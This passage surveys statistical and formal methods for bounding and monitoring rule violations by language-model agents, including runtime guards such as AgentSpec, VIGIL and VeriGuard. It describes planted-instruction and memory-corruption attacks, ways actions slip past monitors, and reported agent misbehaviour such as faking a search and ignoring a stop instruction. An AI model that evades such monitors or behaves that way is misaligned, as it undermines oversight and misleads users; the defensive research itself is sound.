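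These bounds assume that the analyst knows which moves are possible. For a chain with one state per label, the analyst can easily meet this assumption by allowing every move between the five states and accepting wider bounds. A chain with richer states may include states that appear in no log, and the analyst can't give a range to a move into an unknown state.

The usual remedy, as in the black-box setting, is to use a known minimum probability for every possible move. If the minimum is 0.01, after 459 visits to a state the chance of having missed a particular move from it is below 1%. Brázdil and colleagues proved that such a minimum, together with upper limits on the numbers of states and actions, is enough to give a guarantee with no time limit. However, Kueffner and colleagues describe the number of samples required as astronomical even for toy examples.

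Assuming a minimum probability is also hard to justify for a language model, which usually gives every possible next word some probability, however small. A finite horizon is a better way to limit the effect of unseen moves. If the unseen moves from each state have a total probability of at most 0.0001, they can add at most 0.02 to the violation probability over 200 steps.

For rules about endless runs, the result can depend on whether a probability is tiny or zero. The never-ending office agent keeps the eventual-approval rule with probability 1 however unlikely approval is, but breaks it with probability 1 if approval is impossible, so a range for the approval probability that includes zero allows both answers. Bahmani and colleagues call a model *stable* if every move is either impossible or has a lower limit above zero, and show that stable models allow simpler algorithms. They tested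 their algorithms on models of drones and spacecraft with up to 14.9 million transitions.

### Bounds that allow repeated checks

Companies rarely analyse their logs just once. A team might recalculate the upper bound every week and release the agent when the bound falls below a limit. This is unsound with ordinary 95% confidence intervals, because the team gets a new chance to be wrong each week and stops only when the result looks good.

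Kueffner and colleagues show that, for the common kinds of interval, there are cases in which the interval is certain to exclude the true probability at some point if someone keeps collecting data and checking. They found this error in most earlier work on learning interval models by repeated sampling, and it invalidates that work's proofs of correctness.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error among all future checks. The *i*-th check can use a share of 6/(π²i²), since these shares add up to 1. The first check gets 61% and the tenth gets 0.6%. For the office agent's seven unknowns, this makes the Hoeffding range at the tenth check about 38% wider than it would be if that check used all the permitted error.

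A *confidence sequence* does this more efficiently. It gives a new range after every observation, with a stated probability that all the ranges, however many there are, contain the true value. Many confidence sequences rely on Ville's inequality, as the betting test for certificates does. Bets are placed against each candidate probability, and the range keeps the candidates against which the bets have not yet won much. Because the ranges hold at every sample size, they also fix a small flaw in the 1,000-run example, where the number of moves from each state was random rather than fixed in advance.

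Kueffner and colleagues compared how many samples 20 methods needed on standard models. On average, their best method needed 1.3 times as many samples as whichever method needed the fewest on each model, and the earlier method they consider sound needed 50 times as many. The main advantage of their best method is that it directly bounds the average risk of a state's successors, without first finding a range for each transition probability.

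Much of the improvement came from simpler changes. The earlier method collects runs in very large batches, and a similar one with batches a thousand times smaller scored 22. Better intervals and a better division of the permitted error lowered the score of the same general approach to 5.9. Confidence sequences and the new way of sampling account for the rest, a further reduction of more than fourfold.

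These methods let the analyst restart the system and choose actions while sampling. With ordinary logs, the analyst can still use confidence sequences for the ranges but can't direct sampling towards the states where more data would help most.

### Unfamiliar environments and hidden states

An agent that works for many companies faces a different chain in each. Pooling the companies' logs would give an average chain that might fit none of them. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) gives a method for making claims about an environment the agent has not yet met. Its main example is a drone flying in changing wind.

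The method uses one group of sampled environments to train a policy and another to test it. For each test environment, it learns an interval model from sample runs and computes a bound on the policy's performance. It then combines these bounds into a single guarantee about a new environment from the same source.

Suppose a company tests its finished office agent in 50 randomly chosen offices and the highest violation probability is 4%. If those 50 figures were exact, the company could say with 95% confidence that at most 5.8% of all such offices have a violation probability above 4%, because (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ is about 0.05. In practice, each figure is only a bound that holds with some confidence. Schnitzer and colleagues' main theoretical result accounts for this second source of error. The analyst can also leave out the worst few offices, which lowers the 4% but raises the 5.8%.

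A label may also hide which situation the agent is in. After a confidential read, the record might contain an instruction planted by an attacker. Suppose this happens in 1% to 5% of reads, and the agent sends immediately afterwards with probability 0.8 if the instruction is there and 0.05 if it isn't. The risk of an immediate violation after a read is then between 0.058 and 0.088, and a conservative monitor would use 0.088.

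Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, build monitors on this principle. They learn a hidden Markov model with ranges for its probabilities, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the ranges gives for the trace so far. If the true model lies within the ranges, the reported risk is never lower than the risk calculated from the true model. The calculation takes time polynomial in the length of the trace. In tests on autonomous systems, these monitors were safer and more accurate than classifiers trained directly on the same amount of data.

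The states are hidden while the monitor is in use, but Skurka and colleagues learn the model from simulated runs in which the states are visible. They also assume that the possible moves are known, for instance from the laws of physics. A developer can get similar data for planted instructions by putting them in test records and noting where they are. But no simulator can record a hidden situation inside a language model that nobody has defined. The proof that the learned ranges converge applies only as the amount of data grows without limit, so it does not establish how confident a developer can be after a given number of runs.

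## Estimating violations from repeated runs, with no chain

So far, every calculation has needed a Markov chain, whether the analyst knew it, learned it or bounded it. The violation probability itself does not depend on one. For a horizon of *H* steps, it is

Pr(violation) = Σ_w P(w) · V(w).

The sum covers every trace *w* that finishes within *H* steps or is still going at step *H*. P(w) is the probability that the agent produces *w*, and V(w) is 1 if *w* puts the monitor in its violation state and 0 otherwise. Even if the agent's choices depend on everything it has read, it produces each trace with some probability, so it has a violation probability.

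An analyst can estimate this number by running the agent many times and taking the fraction of traces that break the rule. If the runs are independent and take place under the conditions the claim covers, each one breaks the rule with exactly the probability in the formula. This method, called *statistical model checking*, is usually used to analyse chains that are known but too large for the exact calculation. As Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, the program doesn't have to store the states, so its memory use does not grow with the chain.

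However, every run must have the same violation probability. *Statistical Model Checking* warns that the technique does not work for models that combine random behaviour with choices that have no assigned probabilities. If an attacker can choose what to write to the office agent, the violation probability depends on what the attacker does, so runs against one attacker don't give an estimate for another.

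Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose counts of this kind for groups of language model agents but have not yet reported any experiments. A program would check each trace against a list of conditions, find the first step that breaks one, and report how often the agents comply across random seeds.

### How many runs an estimate needs

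Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the ranges for single moves in an interval chain, applies to whole runs as well. For an estimate within ε of the truth with confidence 1 − δ, the number of runs *k* must satisfy

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, this formula gives 185 runs, which is also the smallest number of traces ProbGuard uses for a driving chain. An error of 0.01 requires 18,445 runs, because ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many. The number of runs does not depend on the size of the system. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares this to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on the number of people asked and not on the size of the population.

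Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than necessary when violations are rare. Suppose 300 runs contain no violation. If the violation probability were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the probability is at most about 1%. A single violation in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%. For *k* runs without a violation, the limit is roughly 3/*k*, so a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million such runs.

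The textbook confidence interval, which assumes the observed share follows a bell curve, can fail badly here. An agent that breaks the rule in 1% of its runs has a 61% chance of completing 50 runs without a violation. The textbook interval would then be zero to zero, which excludes the true value. Budde and colleagues found that many statistical model checkers use unsound intervals of this kind, and they recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval.

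A company may only need to know whether the probability of a violation is above or below some limit. To decide this, Daca and colleagues use a *sequential probability ratio test*, which the analyst can check after every run. The analyst picks two values on either side of the limit, such as 0.5% and 2%, and tracks how many times more likely the results are under the first than under the second. Stopping when this ratio reaches 19 or 1/19 keeps the chance of a wrong answer to about 5%.

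Each clean run multiplies the ratio by 0.995/0.98, so 194 clean runs in a row are enough to choose the lower value. A violation divides the ratio by four, which takes 92 more clean runs to offset. If the true probability lies between 0.5% and 2%, the test may give either answer.

### One set of runs for many rules

An argument for learning a chain is that it can answer questions about many rules. Recorded traces can do this too, because the analyst can run any number of monitors over them. The only difficulty is that with more monitors, there are more chances for at least one estimate to be far off. The union bound deals with this by dividing the permitted error among the monitors. For *N* monitors, the requirement becomes

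k ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

Because *N* appears inside a logarithm, it can be enormous. Consider every possible monitor with five states for the labels "work", "confidential read", "approval" and "external send". "Finish" can be left out if all the traces are complete, since it only marks the end. The monitor's table has 5 × 4 = 20 entries, and each entry is one of five next states, so there are 5²⁰ possible tables. Any of the 2⁵ sets of states could be the ones that count as a violation. The first row can always be the starting state. This gives

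N = 5²⁰ × 2⁵ ≈ 3.05 × 10¹⁵

monitors, and the formula then requires 1,968 traces. With 95% confidence, those traces estimate the violation probability for all three quadrillion monitors to within 0.1 at once. Many of the monitors are duplicates with their states in a different order, so the true requirement is somewhat lower.

| Monitors covered | Number of monitors | Traces for an error of 0.1 |
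|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 185 |
| A list of 100 rules | 100 | 415 |
| All with three states and four labels | 4.3 million | 948 |
| All with five states and four labels | 3.05 × 10¹⁵ | 1,968 |
| All with ten states and four labels | about 10⁴³ | 5,137 |

The analyst can choose the rule after looking at the traces, as long as its monitor belongs to the class. An auditor could search all five-state monitors for the worst result and still rely on the stated error. But an error of 0.01 requires about 197,000 traces for the five-state class.

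The guarantee requires a limit on the number of monitor states. Without one, someone could build a monitor that flags only the traces in the logs. It would flag every recorded run but perhaps almost no future ones.

We can therefore answer many questions about the current agent without a chain. A chain is more useful for predicting the effect of a change, such as staff approving more requests, because the old traces contain no runs under the new conditions.

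### Risk in the middle of a run

Counting whole runs gives the risk at the start of a run, but an alarm like Wang and Wei's needs the risk from the agent's current state.

Recorded runs can provide some of this information. In 1,000 runs of the example office agent, about 667 include a confidential read. The share of those runs with a violation estimates the risk just after the first read to within about 0.05 of its true value, 17/28. But this is an average over all first reads. A read of a particular record after a particular request might occur in three of the runs or in none, which is too few to estimate its risk.

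If the team has a test copy of the agent and can save its whole situation, including the mailboxes, it can restart the agent from that point 185 times and estimate the probability of a violation from there without a chain. This would usually take too long to serve as an alarm for a run in progress.

### Runs without a time limit

With a finite horizon, every run gives a definite result, and Daca and colleagues point out that the analyst needs no information about the system beyond the runs. Without a horizon, a run that has not broken the rule might still break it later.

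For the office agent this is a minor problem, because an agent that has finished can no longer break the rule. After 20 moves, 37.2% of runs have broken the rule, 56.3% have finished without breaking it, and 6.5% are still going. The eventual violation probability is therefore between 37.2% and 43.7%, and longer runs would narrow the range. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar idea to decide whether a probability is above a limit. Its program checks the rule and its opposite together to find a time at which the program can stop.

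If an agent never finishes, a run with no violation so far remains undecided. Stopping runs at step 200 still gives a valid lower bound on the probability of an eventual violation, since any violation before then counts, but it gives no upper bound below 1. No finite part of an endless run can settle a rule such as "every request eventually gets an answer". For such rules, Fischer notes that estimates from fixed-length runs carry no statistical confidence, however accurate they happen to be.

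Daca and colleagues give the example of a small chain in which a run has entered two states and keeps moving between them. If there is no way out, the probability of reaching the target from the start of the chain is 0.5. If one of the two states has a very unlikely move to the target, every run eventually reaches it and the probability is 1. No finite run can rule out such a move.

The remedy is again to know a minimum probability for every possible move. If that minimum is 0.01, Daca and colleagues' program can stop the run after 500 visits to each of the two states, with 99% confidence that the run could never leave that pair.

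A longer run may pass through several sets of states that look final but are not. The program therefore divides the permitted error among them, as for repeated checks, with δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second, and so on. The program also works with a monitor or a more general automaton, because it can build the product chain as the run proceeds.

Sampling worked very well on some large systems, including a protocol model with about 1.7 quadrillion states, where the sampling program took 31 seconds and the exact calculation ran out of time. On an artificial chain with only 39 states, the exact calculation took two seconds and the sampling program ran out of time. Runs of that chain pass through many sets of states that look final, so its structure affects the sampling time more than its size does.

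Other methods use different facts about the chain. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses a quantity called the recurrence time to choose a run length such that stopping there changes the answer by at most ε. Sampling adds a second error. To keep the total error within 0.1, an analyst could allow 0.05 for each, which takes 738 runs of that length.

For a language model agent, nobody knows the recurrence time, and a useful minimum probability is hard to justify. The program of Daca and colleagues must also detect when a run revisits a state, which an ordinary log of labels does not allow. A company that wants a guarantee from sampling alone should therefore state its claim for a finite horizon.

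### Rates too low to observe

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. They note that the method can miss rare failures, since one that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

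Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of about 21. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and the later rate was 35.2. A larger sample would not have fixed this, because most of the error came from differences between the test system and the real one.

If the agent is a Markov chain, the analyst can estimate much lower rates by multiplying transition probabilities. Suppose a violation requires three unlikely moves, each with a probability of 1%. A few thousand visits to each state are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and their product is one in a million. But an agent that has made one mistake may be more likely to make the next, and then the product could be far too low.

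*Importance sampling* can estimate low rates without this assumption. The analyst runs an altered agent that breaks the rule more often, then gives each violation a smaller weight to correct for the change. Suppose the office agent sends straight after a read with probability 0.001, and the altered agent does so with probability 0.5. Each violation counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a violation. If the altered agent sends straight after 50 of 100 reads, the estimate for the original agent is 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001.

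The weight of a whole run is its probability with the original agent divided by its probability with the altered one. The environment responds to the same actions with the same probabilities for both agents, so those probabilities cancel. The analyst therefore needs the probabilities of the agent's outputs but no model of the office.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied this to harmful replies from small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They made the altered model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations, which requires access to its weights. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

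Some of their estimates are far lower, such as a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to one question. They drew only 10,000 ordinary samples per question for comparison, too few to check a figure that small. One rewording of the question raised the estimate to 0.0015. The experiments covered only single replies. In a long agent run, the weight is a product of many ratios, so a few runs can dominate the estimate and make it unreliable.

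In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model produces a reply of at least 20,000 tokens (word pieces), using only the model's replies. Their program sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% that got the longest replies. It then varies those prompts to build a new group of 1,000 whose replies are all at least as long as the shortest reply among the prompts it kept, and repeats the process.

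For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final group reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 replies, and plain sampling would have found about one case in that many.

The prompts were token strings chosen with the help of a small language model, not realistic requests. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them for Claude. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as comparisons between models under fixed conditions, not as rates to expect in use. They also claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they checked by plain sampling.

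The method works in stages because a reply can grow gradually towards the length limit. The office monitor has only one stage before a violation, "pending". A monitor that counts down to a deadline has a stage for every remaining step, so it would suit the method better.

### Forecasting beyond the sample

Extrapolation can also provide figures for rates below the reach of a sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate a separate probability *p* for each query, which is the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. For an agent, the query would be a task and *p* the violation probability on that task. They convert each probability to a score,

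ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line, aψ + b. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to find the score that only one query in *n* would exceed.

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻³. Then −ln p has fallen to three quarters of its value, so the forecast is 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.006, for 10,000 queries and about 0.02 for 100,000.

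Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, versus about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. About 72% were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little computation, rather than the total probability of all replies that would give the same information.

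The method assumes that the queries in the test and in later use come from the same source, which would be false if an attacker adapted to the model. It also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, which could be false if later use produces a kind of failure absent from the test. Jones and colleagues checked the line only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. The forecasts have no confidence limits. A company can use them to decide which behaviours to test further, but a forecast of one in a million is much weaker evidence than 3 million independent runs without a violation.

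## What a monitor can conclude or prevent during one run

Someone watching a single run of the office agent wants to know whether that run will break the rule, or wants to prevent the violation. Knowing that the violation probability is 1% is little help with either. *Runtime verification* is the study of what a monitor can conclude from the trace so far, and *runtime enforcement* is the study of how it can intervene. For some rules, both can be done without probabilities.

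### What a finite trace can settle

A standard monitor returns "false" after a bad prefix and "true" after a *good prefix*, which is one whose every continuation satisfies the rule. Otherwise, it returns "inconclusive". The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that a "true" or "false" verdict is permanent.

Suppose a rule requires the agent to do only ordinary work until a human gives approval, and requires that approval eventually come. After the trace "work, work", the monitor's verdict is inconclusive. It becomes "true" if the next label is "approval" and "false" if the next label is "confidential read". *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) uses a rule of this form to show that an inconclusive trace can still lead to either verdict.

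A monitor can never reach a verdict on the rule "every request is eventually answered" if the agent runs forever. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) shows that after any prefix, the future could consist only of requests, which would break the rule, or only of answers, which would satisfy it. Researchers call a prefix *ugly* if no extension of it is good or bad, and every prefix is ugly for this rule.

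Such rules are common. Fischer cites a study of 97 formulas from a collection of typical software requirements. For 43 of them, the standard monitor stayed inconclusive on every trace. He calls a rule monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that leads to a verdict. The office rule is monitorable because a read followed by a send always leads to "false". Other researchers define the term differently, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* compares several definitions.

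This problem is easy to avoid for many agents. Adding a deadline to the rule, such as requiring an answer within 100 steps, gives it bad prefixes. If the agent finishes, the monitor can also wait until the end and check whether any request is still open. The problem remains for endless runs with no deadline.

### A verdict when the chain is unknown

Fischer shows that a monitor can give a verdict even in this case if the run comes from a finite Markov chain. The monitor must observe each state the run visits, and it needs a lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition. It doesn't need the chain's size or exact probabilities.

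The method translates the rule into a deterministic Rabin automaton, so that the run becomes a path through pairs of chain state and automaton state. It then builds a product chain from only the pairs and moves seen so far. It sets the probability of each move from a pair to that move's share of all observed moves from the pair.

No other chain gives a trace a higher probability than the chain whose move probabilities match the frequencies observed in that trace. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its moves. Any probability given to an unseen move must be taken from moves that did occur, which makes the product smaller. Among the moves that occurred, the product is largest when their probabilities match the observed frequencies.

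In this reconstructed chain, the probability of satisfying the rule is always 0 or 1. The chain comes from a single path, which may have passed through several groups, each made up of pairs that can all reach one another. The path never returned to a group after leaving it, so only the last group has no way out. As in the exact calculation for endless runs, the pairs in that group are the ones that recur with probability 1, so whether the automaton accepts depends only on them.

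Unlike the verdicts of a standard monitor, this monitor's verdicts can change during a run. For example, the rule might be "from some point on, the agent only works", with p_min = 0.01. After the trace work, work, work, the reconstructed chain stays in "work" forever, so the verdict is "true". If the agent then reads a confidential record, the verdict becomes "inconclusive", because the trace does not yet include a move out of the new state. If the agent goes back to work, the reconstructed chain moves between "work" and "read" forever, so the verdict becomes "false".

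Fischer therefore attaches a confidence score. It compares the reconstructed chain with the most likely rival for which the verdict might be wrong. Any such rival must have a move out of the last group, since otherwise the same pairs would recur and the verdict would be the same. That move has a probability of at least p_min. Each time the run left the pair in question, it took some other move, and each time this made the rival less likely by a factor of at least 1 − p_min. If the run has left every pair in the group at least *m* times, the trace is at least

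(1 / (1 − p_min))ᵐ

times as likely under the reconstructed chain as under any rival. In the example, the score is 1.02 for the first verdict and 1.01 for the second, so both are close to worthless. A score of 100 takes 459 departures from every pair in the group if p_min is 0.01, and 46,050 if it is 0.0001. With no lower limit, the rival's way out could be as unlikely as we like, and the score would never rise above 1.

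A score of 100 does not mean that the verdict has a 99% chance of being right. Fischer points out that such a probability would require a distribution over all possible chains, which makes little sense for a system that somebody designed. He proves that, with probability 1, the verdict eventually becomes correct and the score then grows without limit, but he gives no bound on when this happens. A run that passes through many groups that only look final also has many chances to reach a high score by luck.

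In a small experiment, Fischer used the score to decide when to stop each test run of a chain in which about 58% of runs satisfy the rule. When the final group was small, stopping at a score of 100 gave an accurate estimate much sooner than giving every run the same length. With larger groups, the monitor needed many more steps to reach that score, and the advantage disappeared.

This work builds on *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020), which had a different aim. It describes a program that restarts a run whenever the run looks unlikely to satisfy the rule. Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the program restarts only finitely often and the last run satisfies the rule, provided only that the rule has some chance of holding.

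The simplest version of the program restarts as soon as the reconstructed chain would break the rule, which can be far too early. Suppose a run must pass through ten successive states to reach its goal and has a one-half chance of staying put at each step. The first time it stays put, the state looks like a dead end and the program restarts. On average, only one run in 1,024 reaches the goal without a restart. A bolder version waits longer after each false dead end, which brings the expected number of restarts close to the minimum. Restarting suits a test system better than a live office, because it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

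Both methods need visible states. Esparza and colleagues explain that earlier monitors for hidden Markov models either needed the model in advance or could not check many rules about infinite runs. They avoid this by having the monitor detect when a run returns to a state it has visited before. An ordinary log of labels doesn't show when a state repeats. Treating the agent's whole history as its state doesn't help either, because no history ever repeats and Fischer's monitor would return "inconclusive" at every step.

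### When the unsafe state is hidden

If the monitor cannot observe the state, it can still estimate the probability that the state is dangerous. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The aircraft's sensors report the vehicle's position with some error, and the monitor must decide from a sequence of these reports whether to abort the landing.

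The *risk of a trace* is the average danger of the states the system could now be in, weighted by their probabilities given the trace. If danger is either 0 or 1, the risk is the probability that the system is in a dangerous state. For a known hidden Markov model, a program can update the probabilities after each label. If nobody can assign probabilities to some of the choices, such as where the vehicle's driver goes, Junges and colleagues take the highest risk over all the ways those choices could be made. Updating every possible set of probabilities can require exponential memory, but they found a method based on model checking that takes polynomial time.

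Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, ask when a finite automaton can replace this calculation. In their example, a car is on a dry stretch of road, on an icy stretch, or off the road. Its sensor reports "dry" on a dry stretch and "icy" in both other cases. These are the probabilities of the car's next state:

| Present state | Dry | Icy | Off the road |
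|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Icy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Off the road | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the trace dry, icy, the risk that the car has left the road is 0.1. A second "icy" raises it sharply. Three paths fit the trace dry, icy, icy:

- dry, icy, icy, with probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225
- dry, icy, off the road, with probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225
- dry, off the road, off the road, with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

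They add up to 0.55, and the car is off the road at the end of the last two. The risk is therefore 0.325/0.55 = 13/22, or about 0.59. If the alarm should go off when the risk exceeds 0.25, a correct monitor for traces of up to three labels only has to detect two "icy" reports in a row, and does no arithmetic while the car is moving.

Checking that a monitor is correct is much harder than running it. The analyst must show that the monitor never misses an alarm or raises a false one on any trace up to the horizon. A single counterexample is enough to prove the monitor wrong, and a computer can check it quickly. Van der Maas and Junges prove that deciding whether a monitor is correct is coNP-complete, so no algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Their proof turns a logical formula into a hidden Markov model. Each relevant trace assigns true or false to every variable,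 and its risk is 1 exactly when that assignment satisfies the formula. Finding a trace with a risk of 1 is therefore as hard as satisfying the formula, and even approximating the risk of the most dangerous trace is hard.

Their tool, ToVer, often succeeds anyway. It treats the search for a misjudged trace as a planning problem, in which a planner picks the next label at each step to try to reach a state that the monitor gets wrong. The planner must pick the same label whatever the hidden state is, because a trace is a single sequence. ToVer also builds monitors. A learning algorithm proposes an automaton, the checker looks for a misjudged trace, and the algorithm uses any trace it finds to improve the automaton.

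In a refuelling task, ToVer proved that a 31-state monitor made no mistakes on about 10²² traces of up to ten labels. The checks for missed alarms and false alarms took about six seconds each. For another task's 257-state monitor, the check for false alarms alone took 82 minutes. Checking time also grows quickly with the horizon, even for tiny models. For the three-state car model and a two-state monitor, the check took at most a second with a horizon of 10 and about 21 minutes with a horizon of 25.

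For comparison, van der Maas and Junges trained monitors using up to 100,000 sampled traces instead of the proof. In 6 of 38 cases, the monitor missed alarms it should have raised.

These proofs require the full hidden Markov model, including its probabilities. In the earlier example of planted instructions, the office agent sends straight after a read with probability 0.8 if the record contains one and 0.05 if it doesn't. If 2% of records contain one, the probability that the agent has read a planted instruction, given such a send, is 0.016/(0.016 + 0.049), or about 0.25. It is 0.14 if 1% of records contain one and 0.46 if 5% do. A monitor proved correct for a rate of 2% and an alarm threshold of 0.3 would therefore raise no alarm after this trace, but it should raise one if the actual rate is 5%.

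### Refusing the offending action

Blocking avoids all these difficulties when the rule has bad prefixes. Before the office agent acts, the monitor looks up which state the proposed action would lead to. If that state is "violation", the monitor blocks the action and stays in its current state.

The monitor starts outside "violation" and blocks any action that would move it there, so the trace of completed actions never contains a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. This proof doesn't depend on transition probabilities or on the agent's memory, its training or the people who write to it, so it holds even if the agent is trying to break the rule.

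Prevention requires every relevant action to pass through the monitor, correctly labeled, before it takes effect. Labeling an external send in advance is easy because the agent proposes it, but labeling a confidential read is harder because a search may unexpectedly return a confidential record. To enforce a ban on such reads, the monitor would have to check the search results before the agent sees them.

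A monitor also can't enforce some rules that have bad prefixes, because the step that breaks them is not an action it can refuse, such as a send. If every confidential read must get an approval within ten minutes, the rule is broken when the tenth minute passes without one. The monitor can't keep time from passing or make a human approve the read.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a system of this kind for language model agents. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check, and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money to someone who is not a verified family member, the system pauses and asks the user. It can also end the task, carry out a preset action, or ask the language model to reconsider.

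In tests across ten hazard categories, AgentSpec's rules stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any of the hazardous instructions it was given, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category. With AgentSpec, a simulated self-driving car also obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios that had previously led to violations or left the car stuck.

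Wang and colleagues say that the rules caught over 90% of risky programs for an agent that writes and runs code. Their table shows 333 programs flagged out of the 422 the agent tried to run, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the intended flaw. The users who inspected the flagged programs judged 58 harmless and let them run.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results give little evidence about risks that nobody has described. When the language model o1 wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught about 71% of the robot's hazardous instructions and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. The proof above guarantees that a monitor enforces the rule it is given, but that rule may differ from what people intended.

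### Rules about the whole trace

Many violations are visible only across several actions. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent used video from a car's camera to estimate how the camera had moved, then used the estimate to pick out moving objects. A rule required the agent to validate such estimates before using them. The agent skipped this step, but each of its tool calls was acceptable on its own and the final output passed its format checks.

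Before each tool call, VIGIL adds the call to the trace so far and uses a logic solver to check whether the extended trace would break a rule. Its rules can require two steps to concern the same object. The three-state office monitor cannot enforce this when the agent has read several records. VIGIL refuses calls that break a prohibition or lack a required earlier step. It checks rules that require something to happen later only when the run ends, so it can detect violations of those rules but not prevent them.

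Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule.

| Monitor | Violations caught, out of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Language model reading the whole trace | 48 | 5 |

They attribute AgentSpec's misses to the fact that it judges one pending action at a time. The test used runs that had already taken place, so it measured how well each monitor would have detected violations, not how the agents would have reacted to a refusal.

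VIGIL's misses show why every action has to pass through the monitor. In one run, the agent started a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The rule required an integrity check in between, but only the call to the script passed through VIGIL. Most of the false alarms came from the language model that translates VIGIL's written policies into formal rules. In one case, it dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved one appointment.

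Li and colleagues also ran agents with sets of instructions and tools published by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. VIGIL raised an alarm in 44 of 216 runs, and 34 of these were real violations. In one, the instructions told the agent to stop if a command-line tool was out of date. When its version check failed, the agent carried on with the deployment.

### What blocking costs

The violation probability still matters when the monitor blocks actions. If the monitor does nothing before its first refusal, it refuses something in exactly the runs that would otherwise have broken the rule. For the office agent in the exact calculation, that is 17/42 of runs, or about 40%. What happens to the task in those runs depends on how the agent responds to the refusal.

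How much useful work a monitor blocks also depends on how coarse its rule is. While a read is pending, the office monitor blocks every external send, including a harmless reply about a meeting. A monitor that blocked every action would never allow a violation, but it would also prevent the agent from completing any task.

With AgentSpec, the household robot completed 54.3% of its safe tasks, down from 58.6%. In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) measured how the drop in completed tasks depends on the response to a violation. They attacked agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash in several ways, such as planting instructions in their prompts or corrupting their memory.

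| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Refuse the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Refuse only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Refuse the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

The agents completed 61.7% of tasks when nobody attacked them, so the last response did not reduce task completion on average. Most of the difference came from the explanation. When the attack was in the user's prompt, agents completed under 1% of tasks if the guard only refused actions or calls, and 50.5% if it also asked for a new plan. But when the guard explained without refusing, 11.9% of attacks got through, just as some runs remained unsafe despite ProbGuard's warnings.

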